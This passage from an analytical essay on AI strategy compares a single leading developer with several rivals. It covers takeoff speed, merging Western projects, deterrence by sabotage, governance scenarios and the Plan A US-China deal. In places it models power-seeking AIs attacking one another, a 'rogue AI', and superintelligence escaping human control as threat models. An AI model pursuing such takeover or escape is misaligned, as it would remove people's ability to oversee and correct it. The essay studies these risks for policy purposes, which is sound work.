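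After his correction, Kokotajlo still thought a slow takeoff could produce a decisive advantage if enough of the progress happened in one place. He guessed that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start would probably have enough. Christiano accepted that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but not that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company might gain control of its own government through lobbying and political campaigns. His argument therefore gives more reason to fear the largest developers and their governments than a small company with a few secrets.

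Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reach a related conclusion with their model of two power-seeking AIs. If takeoff takes the same time for both, the second finishes as far behind as it started, so the length of takeoff cancels out of the equation. In their example, if the lag is months while attack and defence take days, the chance of a single winner is at least 92 per cent.

A fast takeoff can still matter in this model if it makes the AI more capable at the moment it can first attack. In the earlier example, with a lag of 15 units of time, an attack time of 30 and a defence time of 3, the first AI almost never won. If greater ability makes both attack and defence ten times as fast, the attack takes 3 units. The second AI needs 15.3 units to catch up and protect itself, so the first almost always wins with the same head start.

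### Less time to notice errors

A fast takeoff helps one actor pull ahead but also leaves it less time to discover that something has gone wrong. Suppose researchers need two months to find and correct a serious failure in a model. They could do this 18 times during a three-year takeoff but only twice during a four-month one. If each round removed half the remaining flaws, a quarter of the original flaws would remain after two rounds and almost none after 18. Flaws that no test can detect would remain in either case.

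Takeoff speed also affects the optimistic case. Garriga-Alonso is optimistic partly because developers can fail many times and learn from each failure. Transformer quotes his explanation that this is possible because progress has been "extremely smooth" and no single new model will give its owner a decisive advantage. Leike likewise expects developers to improve their safeguards a little with each new model. In a fast takeoff, developers can't count on so many small steps. Someone who believes alignment is easy because people can learn by trial and error should therefore be less confident if they expect a fast takeoff.

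A leader can slow its own takeoff by pausing, but only while its lead lasts. Without a pause, its tests may be out of date before they are finished. At today's pace, AI advances by about one point on Epoch's index during a four-week test. At ten times that pace, it would advance by about 11 points, so the leader would be using a very different model by the time it learned whether the old one was safe.

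A fast takeoff makes a single leader more likely, but it also weakens the outside checks that such a leader needs. If a leader makes 30 months of progress in three months, its competitors may not understand its systems well enough to expose a fault or contain a rogue AI.

### Is AI research already speeding up?

A tenfold speed-up would come from a feedback loop in which better AI does more research and the research produces better AI. The strength of the loop determines how quickly takeoff happens. Suppose the pace of AI research doubles in the first year. If each later doubling takes 20 per cent less time than the one before, research will be eight times as fast after three doublings, or about 29 months. If each takes half as long as the one before, research will reach that pace in 21 months. If doublings take increasingly long because new ideas become harder to find, the loop fades out.

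So far the evidence is mixed. Epoch's index has risen steadily since September 2024, which gives no sign of a takeoff. The length of the tasks AI can complete on its own, as measured by METR, has grown exponentially for several years. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the growth rate seems to be increasing, though he adds that it's hard to tell because METR's tasks are now too easy for the best models. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* also finds a possible recent upward bend, but only "if you squint".

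By early 2026, according to Leike, Claude wrote almost all of his team's research code and did most of the reading of test transcripts. Yet in an informal poll at Anthropic in late 2025, alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25 per cent of their staff to keep their AI tools. If the remaining staff with AI could do as much as the full team without it, AI made each of them about 11 to 33 per cent more productive. This suggests that AI can write nearly all of a team's code without making its research close to ten times as fast, though models have improved a great deal since the poll.

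The companies expect much more. In a September 2026 essay, OpenAI reported a "strong expectation", based on internal results, that the current speed of progress could continue until AI is improving itself. It expects jumps in ability over the next few years at least as large as recent ones, and calls for extreme caution. Outsiders can't check those results, and OpenAI benefits commercially if people believe its products will soon be much better. But OpenAI also says it will hold back further scaling if necessary, which would cost it money.

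Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI fully automating AI research is the end of 2028. If he is right, today's leads matter mostly as starting positions for what follows. A seven-week lead between American companies would matter little at the present pace. But if the leader alone became ten times as fast for those seven weeks, its lead could grow to more than a year's progress at the present pace.

### Difficulty and speed together

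Alignment difficulty most directly affects the margin claim, that a leader could use its lead for alignment, but it also affects the claim about racing pressure. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety level depends on its lead divided by the time a developer could save by dropping its precautions. Suppose the rivals are bitter enemies and the leader is nine months ahead. If the precautions take two weeks, the leader can be completely safe. If they take a year, it chooses a safety level of 0.75, and if they take ten years, only 0.075. A fast takeoff adds to the pressure by making winning more valuable, unless the follower is so far behind that it gives up.

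Nonproliferation depends more on takeoff speed. If progress is steady, followers match the leader's abilities within months, and the leader has no special power to stop them. After a fast takeoff, it might have that power. But using it for a pivotal act requires an aligned AI, so the harder alignment is, the less useful this power is. Even if alignment is easy, proliferation is still dangerous, because a perfectly obedient AI can help a terrorist make a biological weapon.

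A single leader can act without negotiating, which is most useful in a fast takeoff, when there is no time to negotiate. It could halt its work at once, but only until a follower caught up. In a slow takeoff, rivals may have years to agree on limits and learn to verify each other's compliance. They would need such an agreement if alignment took a decade, because no developer is far enough ahead to pause for that long on its own.

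The grid shows where each claim holds for a careful leader with a usable lead of three to nine months. In the right-hand column, the leader's research speeds up tenfold before its followers' does.

| Time alignment needs | Steady progress | Tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| About two weeks | The margin and racing claims hold, but a much shorter lead would do. Nonproliferation holds only until followers catch up. Coordination adds little, because rivals have time to agree. | The margin claim holds if the leader stops to do the work. Racing pressure falls if followers give up. Nonproliferation may hold, because an aligned AI could help stop others. Coordination holds. |
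| Three months to a year | The margin and racing claims are at their strongest. Nonproliferation gives defenders some months to prepare. Coordination holds for a short pause. | The margin claim holds if the leader keeps the speed-up to itself. Racing pressure may rise, because victory is worth more. Nonproliferation holds only after alignment succeeds. Coordination holds for an immediate halt. |
| About ten years | The margin and racing claims fail. Nonproliferation fails, because followers have years to catch up. Coordination fails, because only a shared limit could last long enough. | The margin claim fails unless AI can safely do nearly all the research. The racing claim fails. Nonproliferation fails, because the leader can't trust the AI it would use. Coordination holds only for a halt as short as the lead. |

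## Is aiming for a single leader safer than the alternatives?

Even if a single careful leader would be safer than many rivals, trying to create one could still be a mistake, because rivals will respond to the attempt and it may fail. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30 per cent if nobody tries, 20 per cent if somebody succeeds, and 45 per cent if somebody tries and fails, because the attempt has made everyone race harder. Trying then reduces the risk only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If a failed attempt raised the risk to only 35 per cent, the chance of success would need to be above one in three.

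### Merging the Western projects

In a note for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine one such attempt, a single Western project. The US government would merge the country's AGI projects or shut down all but the best one. The pooled compute could lengthen the American lead, unless China merged its own projects in response.

China's response could cancel the benefit of an American merger. Suppose America is seven months ahead and merging its AI projects makes its research 25 per cent faster, so that in a year it makes as much progress as it used to make in 15 months. If China carries on as before, it makes 12 months of progress, and the American lead grows to ten months. If China also merges its projects and becomes 20 per cent faster, it makes 14.4 months of progress at the old pace. The gap is then 7.6 months at the old pace, which China can cover in 6.3 months at its new pace.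 Both countries would reach dangerous AI sooner, and America would have slightly less time to spare than before the merger. Even a longer lead would help only if the American project then slowed down, which is politically difficult for a project meant to beat China.

Hadshar and Davidson tentatively oppose a merger, mainly because it would concentrate power so heavily that a small group might seize permanent control. They also expect little benefit from it, because China would race harder and because the government could regulate several companies and secure each one. They acknowledge that they could be wrong if only a single project can be made secure enough, if regulation fails to restrain competing companies, or if China has too few chips to speed up much. China's present chip shortage makes the last possibility plausible.

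Some people support merging AI projects early because they think a merger will happen anyway, as training becomes too expensive for more than one project. Hadshar and Davidson reply that two projects can both make money if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train. If training costs $100 billion and the market is worth $250 billion, two equal competitors earn $125 billion each. Governments can also control AI through contracts and partnerships without merging projects.

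### Objections to the verdict

One reader of the note objected that its conclusion depends on a low estimate of the risk of AI takeover, because if an AI ends up in charge, it hardly matters how many people shared power before. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10 per cent and admit that they haven't modelled the trade-off.

Whether a merger would make the transition safer depends on how likely AI takeover is without one. Suppose a merger would cut the risk of takeover by a fifth, but would double the risk of dictatorship from 5 to 10 per cent in worlds where people keep control of AI. If the takeover risk starts at 8 per cent, the merger raises the combined risk of takeover or dictatorship from 12.6 to 15.8 per cent. If it starts at 50 per cent, the merger lowers the combined risk from 52.5 to 46 per cent. Two people can therefore agree on a merger's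 effects and still disagree about whether to want one. Hadshar and Davidson would question the assumed cut in takeover risk, since they don't expect a merger to reduce it by much.

Another reader suggested comparing one project with several at the same level of AI ability, rather than on the same date. If a merger speeds up research, the merged project reaches each level earlier, so it has had less time to build its defences. The merger then looks worse than it does in a comparison by date.

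A third objection was that a merger would slow research enormously. According to this reader, many groups working on nuclear fusion learned quickly in the 1960s, but progress became very slow once the field centralised. Others replied that fusion was hard and had to wait for better magnets and materials. If a merger did slow the West, it would delay dangerous AI but shrink the lead over China, so it would suit people who want a slowdown better than people who want a single leader.

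Hadshar and Davidson think the choice between one project and several matters less than how well the government designs either. A single project could do only the basic training and safety testing, then share models nearly as good as its best with companies that adapt and sell them. Or several projects could stay separate but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model. This requirement would give the government much of the power to halt development that a merger is meant to give it.

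### Deterrence by sabotage

A rival that can't catch up may attack. The safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, built a theory of deterrence on this possibility in March 2025. The argument runs as follows:

1. Superintelligence could give one state dominance over all the others.
2. A rival that sees a state approaching superintelligence would rather disrupt the project than risk being dominated.
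3. Rivals can disrupt it, for example with cyberattacks or strikes on data centres.
4. *Rivals can see the project's progress early enough to act.*
5. So no state can expect a bid for dominance to succeed, and each has reason to hold back.

They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers can attack without being destroyed in return. They think states could keep it stable by making clear in advance how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see what happens inside them.

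If the theory is right, trying to create a single leader becomes more dangerous as the attempt nears success. Rivals have little reason to attack a state that is two months ahead, but they have a strong reason to attack at once if it is about to become unbeatable. An attack would then end its lead before it could spend the time on safety.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that this deterrence would last. It works only if a rival can detect a dangerous project and disable it before the project gains a decisive advantage. Suppose detection takes two months, and deciding and attacking take another month. A rival could then stop a project that needs a year to gain that advantage, but not one whose AI has sped up research so much that it needs only two months. The project's security must also be good enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models, but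 poor enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage the project.

Rivals can probably see and reach the largest projects today, because training the best models takes many thousands of advanced chips. They may lose this ability if training needs fewer chips or moves into bunkers. To keep deterrence working, states might have to let each other inspect their data centres, and Barnett and Scher think the arrangement could come to resemble an agreed system for stopping AI development.

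Other critics worry that nobody has defined which activity would justify an attack, and that an attack could lead to war. According to Longterm Wiki, supporters reply that the theory describes an existing situation, and that states can build cooperation and verification on it. This is a reasonable defence of the theory as a warning, since a state can expect sabotage from a frightened rival without endorsing it, but it doesn't show that the threat would keep the peace.

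The political scientist James Fearon questions whether superintelligence would bring dominance. He argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that AGI won't end nuclear powers' ability to destroy each other. If he is right, a follower with nuclear weapons has less to fear from a leader and less reason to attack it. A leader would also gain less from winning, which weakens the case for trying. But a government that expected to be dominated might attack even if Fearon were right.

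In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the danger of miscalculation is greatest in the long period before AGI, when nobody knows who is close to building it. Deterrence by sabotage could lengthen this period, because it would keep every state just below a threshold that nobody can locate exactly.

### Several companies under common rules

A government can avoid much of this provocation by leaving several companies in place and regulating them. If the rules made all American companies slow down together, the companies could use America's lead over China for safety work without merging, and none would lose its place to a domestic competitor. This would need a regulator that understands the technology and can resist pressure from the companies. Hadshar and Davidson warn that badly aimed rules could waste time and safety resources without preventing a disaster. American rules also can't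 bind a Chinese competitor, so the companies could slow down only while America's lead lasted.

One of the companies might still pull far ahead by automating its research. To prevent this, Hadshar and Davidson suggest that outsiders oversee training and that the public get cheap access to models nearly as good as the leader's best. They also suggest requiring the leader to sell its competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best one. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more chips.

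This rule would allow a long lead. If effective compute quadruples every year, a tenfold difference takes about 20 months to build up, which is longer than the lead any AI company has today. But if the leader's research became ten times as fast, it could build up that difference in two months. The rule would still limit how far ahead the leader could get, but it would leave very little time for safety work.

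### Four scenarios

Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compare four ways in which governments might respond to advanced AI. In "Light-Touch", private companies continue much as they do today. In the "US National Project", the government takes control of American development, races to superintelligence and uses it to stop everyone else. "Threat of Sabotage" is the deterrence just described. "Off Switch and Halt" means building the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, then using them. Barnett and Scher rate the four risks of each scenario:

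| Scenario | What it depends on | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Agreement between governments and the means to check it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | A lasting lead and an aligned superintelligence | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Defences that keep up with widely available AI | High | High | Medium | Medium |
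| Threat of Sabotage | Rivals that can see and disable each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Bad lock-in" means that harmful values or institutions, such as a global dictatorship, become permanent. The ratings are judgements by the pair, who expect superintelligence built soon to escape human control by default and so rate any race towards it as very dangerous. A reader who agrees with Garriga-Alonso that present alignment methods will probably be enough would lower the two "High" ratings for loss of control. The "High" rating for war would remain, because a rival may attack a project whether or not the project's AI is aligned.

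The national project is the closest of the four to what supporters of a single leader want. Barnett and Scher list seven ways it could fail:

1. China overtakes it.
2. Dangerous capabilities reach terrorists or hostile states.
3. The attempt leads to war.
4. The project runs out of compute, or its methods stop working.
5. The AI is misaligned.
6. Superintelligence doesn't bring a decisive advantage, for instance because rivals can still retaliate with nuclear weapons.
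7. Somebody abuses the power, or politicians refuse to use it.

Any one of these failures would keep the project from reaching its goal. If it had an independent 90 per cent chance of avoiding each, it would have a 48 per cent chance of avoiding all seven. At 80 per cent each, that chance falls to 21 per cent. Some of the failures are linked, so the true odds could be better than these figures. Some would also be setbacks rather than disasters. If the project ran out of compute, for example, the world would have longer to prepare.

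A national project could also make a later halt easier, because the government would have fewer developers to stop. If the government decided that continuing was too dangerous, it could assign the project's staff to design the technology needed for a global halt. This would require planning from the start. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* lists keeping the option of turning away from rapid development as a high-level priority.

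Barnett and Scher prefer the off switch. Governments could build one without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is, since the same monitoring would help against terrorism and theft. Their institute's later draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs. Members would track AI chips to check that the limits are being followed. People could still use today's AI.

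A halt could last decades, which gives it many chances to fail. A new government might withdraw, and better methods might let people build dangerous AI with unmonitored chips. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that central control of computing power could also serve an authoritarian government. They call the halt an incomplete strategy because it leaves open how development should eventually resume.

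### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project wants a slowdown rather than a complete halt. Its AI 2040 scenario includes an agreement between the United States and China, which the project calls Plan A and presents as a recommendation, not a prediction.

In the interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo gives four principles for Plan A, a deal between countries: buy time, make all AI research public, spread AI widely, and make the progress reversible in case the deal collapses. He considers a monopoly on AI by a company or a president terrible for the world. Plan A would therefore let other companies and countries catch up with the leader, which is the opposite of aiming for a single leader. Each country would regulate its own companies, with no global regulator, and could verify what the others were doing.

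Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) explains how this would work between governments that don't trust each other. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them to licensed data centres that both could inspect. They would then raise a common limit on AI ability. In the mid-2030s, they would pause once AI was about as capable as the best human experts, keep that AI in guarded data centres and use it for alignment research.

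The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of China's chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become decisive. That timeline depends on how fast methods improve. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, then after about six years the hidden 1.5 per cent could do what all of China's chips could do at the start. A secret project could also learn from others' published research. It might not gain on the other projects, which would be improving too, but it could still become dangerous.

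The group gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if it does. He still prefers it because he thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn against people under current conditions. Suppose the risk without the plan is 55 per cent. If a campaign raised the plan's chance of adoption from 5 to 20 per cent, the overall risk would fall from 53 to 47 per cent. The campaign would be worthwhile even though it would probably fail, provided that failing did no harm.

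However, starting the plan and then abandoning it could do harm. Computing power would keep growing during the slowdown, so if the deal broke down, rivals might resume the race with 10 or 100 times as much. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that this matters little to someone who already expects the race to end in extinction, but a great deal to someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent and expects a shortage of compute to prevent an intelligence explosion, because the added compute could make one possible.

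Plan A would let America and China each disable the other's computing power. America would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would need regular encrypted permission from China to keep running. America could similarly disable Chinese data centres in Canada. Neither country could then break the deal and keep the compute it had gained from it.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that vulnerability doesn't necessarily produce stability. He adds that Canada, Mongolia and the countries in the chip supply chain, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, have their own interests and would bargain. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* finds much detail in the plan on monitoring but almost none on how the two governments would make decisions. If their inspectors disagreed about whether a model was safe enough to raise the common limit,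 each government could threaten to destroy the other's compute, but the plan has no procedure for settling the dispute.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement raised the further problem that a government that believed superintelligence was this dangerous might take over the private companies building it before making any deal. Plan A could then begin with two national projects, each able to race if the talks failed.

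In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), Mowshowitz discusses the plan at length without endorsing it. He quotes Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares doubts the plan would work as written, because people and AI systems working together on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. He nevertheless thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades governments to shut development down. In this respect, Plan A fails more safely than a national project. If researchers find alignment too hard, the two countries can extend their pause, whereas a lone leader can pause only until a rival catches up.

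### A lead as bargaining strength

Supporters of a single leader can reply that agreements often fail. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, three years after Russia suspended it. Astral Codex Ten notes that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If an AI agreement collapsed, a careful leader that was still far ahead would have time to make its systems safe, while evenly matched rivals would not. Plan A makes a collapse more dangerous by letting followers catch up. Even if the two sides destroyed the chips they had built since the deal, each would still know the methods the other had published.

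One actor's lead may also make a follower more willing to sign an agreement. Alexander thinks China might accept Plan A partly because it is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie. Kokotajlo compares the deal to the nuclear nonproliferation treaty, in which he thinks the leading power restrained itself to get an agreement.

But the longer the lead, the less reason the leader has to accept an equal split. Suppose the winner of a race gets all the benefits of superintelligence, while a deal splits them equally but carries a 15 per cent risk of a catastrophe that leaves both sides with nothing. The deal is worth 42.5 per cent of the benefits to each side. A follower with a 20 per cent chance of winning the race would sign. The leader, with an 80 per cent chance, should sign only if it thinks racing carries more than a 47 per cent risk of catastrophe. If its chance of winning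 were 60 per cent, it should sign if it thought that risk was above 29 per cent.

An unequal split can solve this problem. If the leader gets 65 per cent of the benefits, the deal is worth about 55 per cent to it, so even with an 80 per cent chance of winning, it should sign once the risk of racing exceeds 31 per cent. The follower's share is worth about 30 per cent, still more than it could expect from racing. The leader can therefore use its lead to get better terms, but only if it is willing to stop using that lead to pull further ahead. The follower must also believe that the leader will keep to the deal, which is harder if the leader could still win by cheating.

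This gives people who favor a lead a reason to want a moderate one, which the leader can trade for an agreement, rather than one so long that the leader sees no need to negotiate. Kokotajlo now thinks America should seek an agreement by regulating its own companies first and then inviting China to match the rules. Chinese developers learn so much from American ones that slowing America would slow China too, so America might lose little of its lead by moving first.

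Some measures help with either strategy. Protecting model weights and research secrets preserves a lead and also makes a halt easier to enforce, because fewer people can continue the work in secret. Export controls can serve both purposes, but Barnett and Scher say they could also antagonise China and encourage it to build its own chip industry. Merging American companies is the step that China could most easily mistake for a new Manhattan Project. A government that is unsure which strategy will work could therefore secure its models and start negotiating at once, and merge its companies only if regulation and talks fail.
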